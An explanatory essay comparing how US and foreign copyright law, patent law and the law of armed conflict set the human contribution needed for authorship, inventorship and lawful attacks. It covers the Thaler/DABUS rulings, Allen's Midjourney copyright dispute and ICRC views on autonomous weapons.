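# How much human involvement counts: copyright, patents and weapons law compared

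## Three laws that ask what a person must contribute

Copyright covers books, pictures and music, patents cover inventions, and the law of armed conflict limits what fighters may do to people and property in war. In all three, legal consequences depend on what a person did. A work needs a human author, an invention needs a human inventor, and an attack, on the most common reading of the law, needs a person who has judged it to be lawful. A person's contribution used to be fairly easy to identify, because most tools did little that their users had not made them do. AI systems now write, draw, design and help to select targets, so lawyers in each field have had to work out how much a person must contribute.

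### What each law does

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, publish and adapt it for a limited time. It protects the work's expression, meaning its particular words, shapes, sounds or arrangement, but not the idea behind it. Anyone may write a play about lovers from two feuding families, but they may not copy a living playwright's dialogue. The usual reason for this distinction, given in the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025), is that copyright exists to promote the free flow of ideas. An author needs very little creativity to qualify, but hard work without creativity is not enough. If the human contribution is too small, there is no exclusive right. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this to material generated entirely by a machine and to material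 whose expression no person sufficiently controlled. A company may still sell such material, but it cannot use copyright to stop competitors from selling it too.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application, in return for a public description of how the invention works. A rival who arrives at the same mechanism independently still infringes, so a patent reaches further into ideas than copyright does. Under US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines applications, takes this definition from court decisions, under which a "general goal or research plan"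 is not enough. The inventor may leave reduction to practice to others. This means making the invention work, or describing it in an application well enough that a skilled person could. If no person conceived the invention, no one can truthfully sign as its inventor, and a patent on it is invalid. A competitor whom the owner sues can ask the court to strike the patent down.

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, binds every side in a war, whatever its reasons for fighting. Three of its principles govern attacks:

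- Distinction obliges the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who have surrendered or lie wounded are protected as well. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment.
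- Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack oblige those in charge to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

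None of these rules mentions autonomous weapon systems, weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The argument that the rules still require human judgement comes largely from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with this body of law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that states and armed groups are abstractions that can apply the law only through people, and that the treaty text addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It adds that a target's status can change within seconds, in ways no formula captures. States meeting in Geneva came close to this position in 2023. According to the ICRC, their expert group agreed that complying with the three principles requires control over such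 weapons.

An attack may be unlawful if the human part in it is too small. In the ICRC's view, a commander who uses a weapon without being able to understand, predict and explain its effects is in much the same position as one who fires blind, and so makes an indiscriminate attack. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths, a difficulty that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. The ICRC insists that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful, but its paper expressly leaves aside how a court or an army would hold them to account.

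### From instruction to result

A generative AI system produces text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. Its core is a model, which consists of computer code and often billions of numerical values that developers set by training the model on very large amounts of existing material. The system converts the prompt into numbers and runs them through the model to build up an output, usually with some randomness. The image generator Midjourney, for example, starts from random visual noise, like television static, and turns it into a picture.

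Someone who asks for a cartoon spaceship decides very little about the image. The system supplies the angle, the colours and the number of windows, and a second run of the same prompt will probably give a different ship. Midjourney users can get nearly the same image each time by fixing the random starting number, called a seed, but this gives them no more control over details such as the windows. Some products also rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model, as ChatGPT does for the image model DALL-E 3. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that even expert researchers have a limited ability to predict how a particular model will behave.

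An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing and taking actions with software tools. In a typical design, a generative model proposes an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes agents in similar terms and reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together over longer periods. Words like "choose" and "autonomy" need not imply that a system has a will of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses "autonomy" only to mean automation without a person in the loop.

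An image generator decides what the prompt left open only once, when it makes the picture, but an agent makes such decisions at every step, and each step builds on the earlier ones. An agent with two reasonable options at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible routes through a task, and its user may look only at the result of one. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) imagine two researchers who ask the same research agent about the effectiveness of climate policy. One gets a report built on econometric models, because the agent happened to find economics journals, and the other gets a report on political feasibility, though neither asked for a particular approach.

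In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, a later version of the argument, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) say that people set the ends and the agent settles the means. They claim that the two contributions often become impossible to separate, because the agent adapts to the user's feedback while the user's thinking adapts to the agent's drafts. They argue that logs do not solve this, because a log records inputs and outputs but not where an idea came from. They support their claim with worked examples and earlier literature, but do not measure how often the contributions become inseparable. The problem matters more when a court must name the author of a paragraph, which requires knowing where the paragraph came from, than when it must decide whether someone controlled an action. A record of what that person knew, what they approved and whether they could have stopped the action can settle much of the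 question of control.

Autonomous weapons also weaken the link between a person's action and its result, often without AI. The user activates the weapon, and a strike is then triggered by a sensor reading that matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. A landmine works this way. The ICRC points out that the user does not choose the specific person or object that sets the weapon off, and probably will not know when or where it will happen.

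### Why compare them

People who deploy AI agents have to oversee them by setting, watching, correcting or stopping what they do, but there is no settled measure of how much oversight is enough. The need for one is growing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* concedes that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what their users want. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes human oversight one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Applying such a principle requires a way to distinguish a person who is overseeing an agent from one who is merely present.

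Copyright, patent law and the law of armed conflict are worth consulting because each has had to draw a line on how much a person must contribute, with real consequences. In 1884, the US Supreme Court was already considering the argument that a photograph was made by a machine and had no author. But copyright and patents reward people for creating and disclosing things, while the law of armed conflict exists to limit suffering, so a threshold that suits one purpose may be far too high or too low for another.

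### Five questions inside "involvement"

The word "involvement" runs together at least five questions, and two people can agree on one of them while disagreeing about the rest.

- Who may count? US copyright and patent law both have a human-only rule, a rule about who may be named as author or inventor, which the courts confirmed when Stephen Thaler sought rights in the output of AI systems. The rule is silent on how much the human must do. In war, the duties fall on human commanders and combatants.
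- How much must they do? A rule that answers this is a sufficiency test. Copyright needs only a slight amount of creativity, but it must be the person's own. Patent law is stricter, since the inventor must have in mind every element of the invention that the patent claims. The law of armed conflict sets no quantity, and the ICRC's position comes down to whether the user knew enough about the weapon and its surroundings to judge the attack.
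- What must their act bear on? In copyright it is the expression, in patent law the idea of the working invention, and in war the use of force and its effects. Predictability matters very differently as a result. The U.S. Copyright Office treats the degree of human control as the issue and accepts that an author may not foresee the outcome, as when a photographer sets up a camera and waits for an animal to walk past. For the ICRC, a user who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has no lawful way to use it.
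- When must they do it? An inventor's idea must be complete by the point where only ordinary skill, without extensive research or experiment, would be needed to make it work. An author contributes while the work is taking shape, and picking a favourite from a machine's finished outputs is not enough by itself. The ICRC places the decisive judgement before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects its targets without anyone. It acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" begins, and the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch.
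- Who must prove it? The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the matter may never come up unless someone contests it. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose any more than trivial AI-generated content and describe what the human author contributed. In war there is no application to examine. The attacker makes the assessment, and where there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, presumes that they are.

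### A commissioned painting

A patron who commissions a portrait, describes the dress and the chair, and sends back two sketches before approving a third is involved in making it, but the painter is still the author. US courts reached the same result for a sculpture that a nonprofit, the Community for Creative Non-Violence, had conceived and commissioned. The appeals court said that detailed suggestions and directions amounted only to ideas, and the Supreme Court held that the artist who designed and made the sculpture was an author. A patron has a stronger claim to authorship if she leaves the maker less to decide. In *Andrien*, a man had told a printer in specific detail how to rescale and reletter a collection of maps, and a federal appeals court treated him as the author because the printer's work was close to transcription.

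If the patron gives her description to an image generator instead, she does not become the author in the painter's place. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's analysis, she has still supplied only ideas and the machine cannot be an author, so nobody owns the expression it generated.

Suppose she also wants an easel. If she asks a carpenter for one that folds into a coat pocket, she has only stated a goal, and he is the inventor of any new hinge he devises to achieve it. If she gives him a fully worked-out design for the hinge and he only has to cut and join the wood, she is the inventor. A complete idea can therefore get her a patent, even though it would give her no copyright.

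A mural is a close, though not exact, everyday comparison for the law of armed conflict. The patron hires a crew to paint her mother's portrait on every blank wall in a district, then goes home. Under a rule like the ICRC's, it would not matter who had the idea for the portrait or who painted it. Before the crew set out, she would have to satisfy herself that she was entitled to paint any wall fitting the description, and that this would stay true while they worked. If she learned of a mistake after they left, she would have to do what she could to call them back.

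## Why only a human can be named as author or inventor

The human-only rule concerns eligibility, not the size of a person's contribution. Suppose one person types "a sunset over a lake" into an image generator, and another draws the whole scene by hand and asks the machine only to sharpen the lines. Both pass the human-only rule because they are human, so only a sufficiency test can distinguish between their contributions. A monkey that takes a photograph of itself fails the human-only rule however much it contributed. In 2018, a US appeals court rejected a copyright claim that campaigners had brought on behalf of Naruto, a macaque that had taken such a photograph.

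Most of the recent rulings on AI systems and the human-only rule come from applications by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who has spent years asking copyright and patent offices and courts to recognise the AI systems he builds as authors and inventors. He told the offices that the machine had worked alone, so his applications were good test cases only for eligibility and left courts almost no human contribution to weigh.

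### Thaler's two campaigns

Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", generated by a system he called the Creativity Machine. On the registration form he listed the machine as author and himself as owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. Thaler asked for reconsideration twice, each time confirming that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and arguing that the Office had no right to require it.

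Thaler told the district court that he had given the machine instructions and directed it, a claim he first made after he sued. The judge held that he had given up that argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left that ruling in place because Thaler had spent only one sentence of his opening brief on it. The court also upheld the Office's refusal to register the work. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in an article also titled *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concludes that human authorship remains a requirement, though the Supreme Court's decision not to review the case doesn't endorse the appeals court's reasoning.

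The patent campaign concerned another of Thaler's systems, DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science". He credited it with inventing a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile of bulges and hollows, and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. He filed in Britain in late 2018 and in the United States in July 2019, and used an international application to seek patents in other countries.

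US applicants must name an inventor, who normally has to sign a sworn statement. Thaler wrote that artificial intelligence had generated each invention, signed the statement on DABUS's behalf and attached a document that purported to assign DABUS's rights to himself. According to the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), he maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention and that any skilled person could have reduced DABUS's output to practice, so on his account the only possible inventor was a machine.

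### How the American courts read the statutes

The patent question was the easier of the two because Congress had defined "inventor". Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, or the individuals if there were several. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, took "individual" in its ordinary sense of a human being. The Supreme Court had read the word that way in another statute, and Congress's general definitions for federal law list individuals separately from companies. Elsewhere, the Patent Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. The judges declined to decide whether an AI system can hold beliefs, but they noted that nothing in the record showed that one can, and that Thaler had submitted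 the statement himself.

Thaler pointed out that the Act allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent, and that "whoever" elsewhere in the Act includes companies. The court answered that the same sentence makes the patent subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also relied on a provision that the way an invention was made cannot rule out a patent. The court read this as a rule about obviousness, which allows a patent on something found through routine testing and has no bearing on who the inventor is.

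Congress never defined "author", so the D.C. Circuit had to infer the meaning from the rest of the Copyright Act. Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, gave seven reasons:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine cannot own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life in this sense.
- After an author's death, the right to end earlier transfers of the copyright goes to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
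- A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature.
- Authors of unpublished works have protection whatever their nationality or domicile, and machines have neither.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work, and machines intend nothing.
- Wherever Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as tools that people own, maintain and repair.

The court acknowledged that no item on this list is decisive. In the nineteenth century, for example, copyright protected books written by married women, although the law barred them from owning the copyright. The court claimed that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

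There is also considerable historical evidence that "author" means a human. The Copyright Office discussed computer authorship in 1966 and formally required a human origin in 1973, three years before Congress passed the present Act. A commission Congress set up in 1974 later concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. The court used this conclusion as evidence of what "author" meant in 1976. It is useful for that purpose, though it poorly describes an image generator that fills in every detail its user left open.

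Thaler's best textual argument was that companies can already be authors. If an employee writes a manual at work, US law treats the employer as the author, even though a company, like a machine, has no widow or natural lifespan. The court replied that Congress wrote only that the employer is "considered the author". A human writes the manual, and the authorship immediately passes to the employer. The Creativity Machine's picture had no human author, so there was no authorship to pass to Thaler.

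The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution itself requires human authors. The court did not decide this, so it remains uncertain whether Congress could extend copyright to machine-made works.

### DABUS outside the United States

Patent tribunals in other countries have nearly all given the same answer, although their statutes differ. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the UK Supreme Court held in December 2023 that this must be a natural person. It also held that Thaler could not claim the patent merely because he owned DABUS, according to *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), from the intellectual property blog The IPKat. The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal had already rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2021, as had New Zealand's High Court in March 2023. The German Federal Court of Justice's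 *DABUS* (2024) cites both rulings and reaches the same conclusion.

In Australia, a single Federal Court judge accepted that an AI system could be an inventor, but the Full Federal Court reversed the decision in April 2022. The country's top court then ended the application, according to Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*. Canada's Patent Appeal Board rejected DABUS as an inventor in June 2025, and Thaler took the case to the Federal Court of Canada, according to GreyB's *Appeal Filed* (2025).

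South Africa granted a patent with DABUS as inventor, but its patent office does not examine claims about inventorship in international applications, so it did not check whether DABUS could be an inventor. The Federal Circuit gave the grant no weight because the South African office was not interpreting American law.

Japan's courts took the rule furthest. The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) noted that the Patent Act requires an inventor's *shimei*, the full name of a natural person, but also accepts a *meishō*, the name of a company or other legal person, for an applicant or patent owner. The court also reasoned that a right to a patent exists only where the statute creates one, and that the Japanese statute creates it only for inventions by natural persons. An invention that an AI system made autonomously therefore cannot be patented, no matter who is named as inventor. Japan's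 Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law.

None of these rulings establishes that DABUS invented anything. The US patent office did not challenge Thaler's account, so the Federal Circuit had to accept it. The parties in Japan did not dispute it either. In Britain, the Supreme Court held that the patent office was right to take Thaler's statements at face value. *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), a post on the Australian blog IPwars, contrasts this approach with the Australian High Court's.

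Since these courts assumed that no person had contributed, they did not have to say how much human contribution would have been enough. The Federal Circuit said it was not ruling on inventions that people make with AI assistance. The D.C. Circuit called disagreements over how much AI had contributed to a person's work "neither here nor there". In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, even Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, asked the Supreme Court only about works "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The amount of human control is the issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a separate dispute over an image that an artist made with Midjourney.

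### When Thaler named himself

Courts in Germany, Switzerland and Britain had to consider whether Thaler could be the inventor in DABUS's place. In Germany, he first asked for DABUS to be named as the inventor. His fallback requests were, in order, a patent with no named inventor, a patent naming himself with a sentence in the description stating that DABUS had created the invention, and a patent naming himself as the person who "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". The Federal Court of Justice accepted only the last. The sentence about DABUS creating the invention would have cast doubt on Thaler's claim to be the inventor. The "prompted" wording presented DABUS as a means he had used.

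The patent office had to accept Thaler's statement naming the inventor because it was clear and consistent. The court said that nobody can verify, during the application procedure, whether the legal assessment behind an inventor's name is correct. Its ruling therefore does not establish that prompting an AI system is enough to make someone an inventor.

Under the court's general standard, a person qualifies as an inventor if their contribution "significantly influenced the overall success". The contribution need not be inventive on its own, but it does not count if it was insignificant to the solution or if the person was only following instructions. The judges listed possible contributions, including making or owning the system, training it, starting the search that produced the invention, and checking and selecting results, but declined to say which would suffice.

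This does not formally lower the contribution required, because the court took the standard from its earlier decisions about human inventors. It may do so in practice, because those decisions also cover co-inventors. If an engineer makes a significant but modest contribution to a team's invention, her colleagues supply the rest and are inventors too. If she makes the same contribution while working with an AI system, she can be the only inventor, even though the system supplied most of the idea. The court accepted this consequence, allowing an applicant to name a human inventor even if they believe the AI system made the main contribution.

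The judges also reasoned that, on current scientific knowledge, no AI system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so it is still possible to identify a human contribution. But this does not show that the contribution meets the standard, which requires significant influence. Whoever built and started DABUS did not necessarily have that influence on the design of a particular container, and the court left open whether building or owning the machine is enough.

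How strict the standard is in practice also depends on who can object. The Federal Court of Justice notes that people who consider themselves the true inventor can claim the application or have the name corrected. If a machine did the inventive work, there may be no such person. Thaler argued in Japan that a falsely named human could keep a patent on a machine's invention because nobody would have standing to challenge it for misappropriation. The Intellectual Property High Court accepted that this could be a problem with the existing law, but left it to the legislature. A false name is riskier in the United States, where a competitor can challenge it in an infringement suit.

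Switzerland went further than Germany. Its Federal Administrative Court, in *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), refused to register DABUS as inventor but ordered the patent office to continue its examination with Thaler in that role. It held that someone qualifies if they contribute substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognise the result as a patentable invention and apply for protection. The law firm Lenz & Staehelin, in *AI cannot be an inventor*, understands the court to have found it sufficient that Thaler recognised the output as a technical solution. This is the closest any DABUS case has come to a sufficiency test. The test is generous because a person could meet the recognition part after the machine had produced the complete idea, whereas the USPTO's guidance requires a person to have conceived the invention.

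Britain refused to accept Thaler himself as the inventor. Two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, he named himself as inventor on a related application. He also stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The High Court held in September 2025 that this was "obviously defective". The British patent office does not normally investigate a plausible claim about who the inventor is, but it can reject one that the applicant's own words contradict. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons noted that the judge declined to discuss what contribution would make someone the inventor of an AI-generated invention. In November 2025 the same judge refused Thaler permission to appeal, according to NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025).

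Thaler's role in making the container was presumably the same in all three countries. Germany and Britain reached opposite results largely because he described that role differently in each. An applicant who wants a patent in either country would be better off describing the AI system as a tool and not claiming that it invented anything by itself.

US copyright is stricter, because the Copyright Office considers whether the named person actually created the material. It refused to register the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* even though the application listed a human author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal, calls the practical effect of the human-only rule "thin", because the rule only requires nominally treating the person who made or used the AI system as the author. This is right about the human-only rule, but the Office applies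 that rule together with its check on who created the material.

### The argument for naming machines

The first argument for recognising machine authors and inventors is that it would encourage people to build and use creative machines. Thaler told the Federal Circuit that patents on AI-generated inventions would promote innovation and public disclosure. A company that cannot get a patent may keep its invention secret. The court called Thaler's arguments speculative and unsupported by the statute or the record.

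The D.C. Circuit answered the corresponding argument about copyright more fully. It reasoned that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so a ban on machine authors cannot discourage them. Judge Millett conceded that this might change, and mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*. People can still earn copyright in works they make with AI assistance. This answers Thaler only in part, because he was concerned about the people who build and operate the machines, and someone who merely starts a machine and collects its output gets no copyright under the present rule.

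Whether that matters depends on how much valuable work would go unmade, and neither court had evidence on this. Some respondents to the Copyright Office's consultation thought protecting AI output would lead to more works, while others feared that large amounts of such output would weaken the incentive for humans to create. The argument for protection is probably stronger for patents. A machine can draw a picture in seconds, and its owner can sell the picture immediately, but a new drug may need years of expensive trials after its discovery, and a company may not pay for them without exclusive rights. Even so, a drug company would usually have scientists whose contribution might qualify them as inventors.

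Thaler's other argument, that the present rule rewards dishonesty, is harder to answer. If only a human can be named, an applicant whose machine did everything can name a person and not mention the machine, while an applicant who tells the truth gets no patent. The IPKat reports that the High Court in London expressed sympathy for Thaler as an apparent victim of his own honesty. Other applicants who named a person for a machine's invention would not have faced the same scrutiny. False names also make the public record useless for measuring how much machines invent.

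But governments could require patent applicants to disclose what an AI system contributed, much as the U.S. Copyright Office already does for registration. This could improve the record without making machines inventors. The British judge saw no basis for intervening unless Parliament or the patent office introduced a duty to identify AI-generated inventions. Such a duty would work only if honest applicants did not lose their patents as a result, or if offices checked enough applications to catch dishonest ones. The German "prompted" wording is a modest example of how a form can mention both the person and the machine.

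Naming a machine as inventor would also leave it unclear who owns the patent. DABUS cannot hold property or sign a transfer, so a country that recognised it as an inventor would need another rule to give the patent to the machine's owner, its user or someone else. Thaler thought the machine's owner should get the patent, but the UK Supreme Court found no such rule in the existing Act.

A legislature might also give a machine's invention weaker protection than a person's. The Intellectual Property High Court asked whether a patent on an AI-generated invention should have the same content as an ordinary one. It considered this a matter of industrial policy and international cooperation, which a court could not settle by interpreting an old statute broadly. The law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025) reports that the Japanese government has begun to discuss policy on the subject.

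### Responsibility for weapons

The law of armed conflict has a similar principle. In 2019 the states negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Like the human-only rule, this principle does not specify how much a person must know or do.

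When no person did enough to count as author or inventor, the public may use the work or invention freely, at least as far as copyright and patent rights are concerned. That result is tolerable and sometimes good. In war, people may be dead, and the Geneva principle is meant to prevent a finding that no one is responsible. Refusing to call DABUS an inventor denies Thaler a benefit, whereas a court that refuses to blame a weapon for an unlawful attack keeps a burden on the people who built it, bought it or sent it out.

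A patent applicant therefore has reason to exaggerate their own contribution and call the AI system a tool, while a commander under investigation has reason to minimise theirs and blame the weapon's software. Thaler was unusual in crediting the machine against his own interest. An officer who said that the machine had chosen the target would benefit from the claim, so an investigator could not expect the same candour.

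## Copyright: control over expression

Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, named himself as the author of an image he had made with Midjourney, so he satisfies the human-only rule that Thaler failed. The Copyright Office still refused to register the image. Allen's lawsuit against the Office is about copyright's sufficiency test, which depends on how much of the image came from him.

To qualify for copyright, a person must have determined some of the work's expression, and what they determined must show at least a little creativity. The U.S. Copyright Office uses "creative control" to mean determining the expression. According to its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect the output of generative AI "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". The protection covers only those elements.

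The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's brief against Allen, gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare. The user has chosen the subject and the style, but these are ideas. The system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line, so the user has determined none of the expression.

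### Photographs, directories and sculptures

The test is older than AI. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company argued that Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde could have no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and held that Sarony's decisions made him the author. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

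The ruling did not cover every photograph, because the Court distinguished Sarony's portrait from a "mere mechanical reproduction". Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, explained in 2008 that copyright protects a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose, background and lighting. Allen cites a law review article claiming that assistants staged the scene and worked Sarony's camera. If so, Sarony may have been more like a film director than the judgment suggests. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that this is irrelevant because the Court did not consider any such help.

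In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a work must originate with its author and have "some minimal degree of creativity" to qualify for copyright. The Court described the required level as extremely low, so a limerick written in a minute almost certainly qualifies. It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could earn a copyright. A company that spends months collecting and checking telephone numbers therefore gets no copyright in an ordinary alphabetical list of them.

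The usual definition of an author comes from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), known as CCNV, a case about a sculpture commissioned by a nonprofit. The author is generally "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The Supreme Court was mainly deciding whether the sculptor had been the nonprofit's employee, so it did not need to say exactly where an idea ends and its expression begins.

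Appeals courts have drawn that line in other commissions. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but she wrote no code and was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and he was not an author either. In *Andrien*, a man who directed the printing of his maps was an author, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified. An author may therefore delegate all the physical work, but not the decisions about expression.

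### What the Copyright Office found about prompts

In January 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to be its authors. It limited this conclusion to the technology generally available at the time. Its legal reason was that prompts work as instructions, and instructions convey ideas. It also made a factual finding. The Office accepted that a very detailed prompt could describe the expression a user wants, but found that the prompt did not control how the system turned that description into output.

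The Office's demonstration used Google's Gemini. The prompt asked for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and added a long list of photographic terms. Gemini produced the cat, the spectacles and the pipe, but left out the "highly detailed wood". It also supplied the cat's breed, colouring, size and pose, which the prompt did not mention, and put the newspaper in a human hand. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture. The experiment shows that a long prompt can leave most of a picture unspecified, but not that every prompt does.

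Some respondents, including the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a person should be the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Office disagrees with them largely about the facts, since it accepts that AI systems could in theory give users so much control that the machine's contribution would become rote. The Kernochan Center, a research centre on law and the arts, raised a problem that better prompts might not solve. If one prompt can lead to countless images, a copyright covering all of them would come close to a copyright in a method of making images, which the Copyright Act forbids.

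A prompt can have its own copyright if it is creative enough, but that copyright covers only the prompt's text, not the picture generated from it.

The Office also compares the user to a patron who commissions an artist. It admits that the comparison is not exact, because a patron can oversee a human artist and understand what the artist contributed. The user of a generative system usually cannot do either, which weakens the user's claim.

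The user of a machine may have a better case for authorship than a patron, because a patron would be taking authorship from the painter, while a machine has no claim to it. In his *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) describes a "black hole" in which nobody owns an image that a person guided a machine to make. However, US copyright law has no rule that gives unclaimed expression to the person most closely involved. A federal appeals court refused to protect a wildflower garden in Chicago because it owed its form to the forces of nature, and the court did not look for a person to credit with nature's contribution.

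Some other legal systems give more weight to the user's efforts. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Beijing Internet Court held in 2023 that a man who used the image generator Stable Diffusion was the author of the resulting picture. The court relied on his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. Japanese guidelines from 2024 treat the number of attempts and the user's choice among several outputs as relevant. British law can protect a computer-generated work that has no human author, by treating whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating it as its author. However, the British government noted in 2022 that no court had applied this rule to AI.

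### Allen and his 624 prompts

Allen wanted a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, performing opera in a grand theatre. He typed a prompt into Midjourney, which returned four images about a minute later. He studied which of his instructions had worked, reworded the prompt and tried again. By his count he entered prompts at least 624 times, which would have given him about 2,500 images, and he estimates that generating and reviewing them took 114 hours. He chose one image, retouched it in Photoshop, and enlarged it with Midjourney's tool and Gigapixel AI. He called the result *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. It won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair.

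Allen applied to register the whole image in September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage and asked for his prompts. He described them only in general terms, and said that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. The examiner accepted that his Photoshop work had added some authorship, and offered to register the image if he excluded the machine-made material. Allen declined. He asked the Office twice to reconsider, and it issued its final refusal in September 2023. He sued a year later.

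The judge in *Allen v. Perlmutter* is William J. Martinez of the federal court in Colorado, according to Law360. The case was still pending on 7 July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there were no reports of a ruling by early December. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggests that the case may offer guidance on how far a person can own what they generate with AI, a question that *Thaler v. Perlmutter* left open.

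The court's decision may offer only limited guidance. The Copyright Office wants the judge to defer to how it applied the law to the facts, while Allen wants him to decide the question anew. To uphold the refusal, the judge would only have to accept that a more than trivial part of the image was not Allen's work. Even if Allen wins, the Office argues, the court can only send the application back for another decision.

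### The government's argument

The Office starts with Allen's statement that his prompts covered the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, composition, use of colour, style and era, and how lifelike the picture should be. The Office considers all of these to be ideas. Renaissance style, for instance, is open to any painter, and no two painters would use it in the same way. The Office also points out that Allen said in his own motion that he "refined this idea over 600 times". The wording proves little, since people use "idea" loosely, but the list of topics does support the Office.

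Allen's complaint describes a more specific plan, including an audience and a large circular window. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he did not claim during the application to have specified the number of people, the dresses, the background or the placement of the lights. This matters because the court normally considers only the material the Office had when it decided.

The Copyright Office compares Allen to an art collector who commissions an artist and rejects several attempts before accepting one. In its view, Allen supplied ideas and approved a result, and Midjourney turned the ideas into expression.

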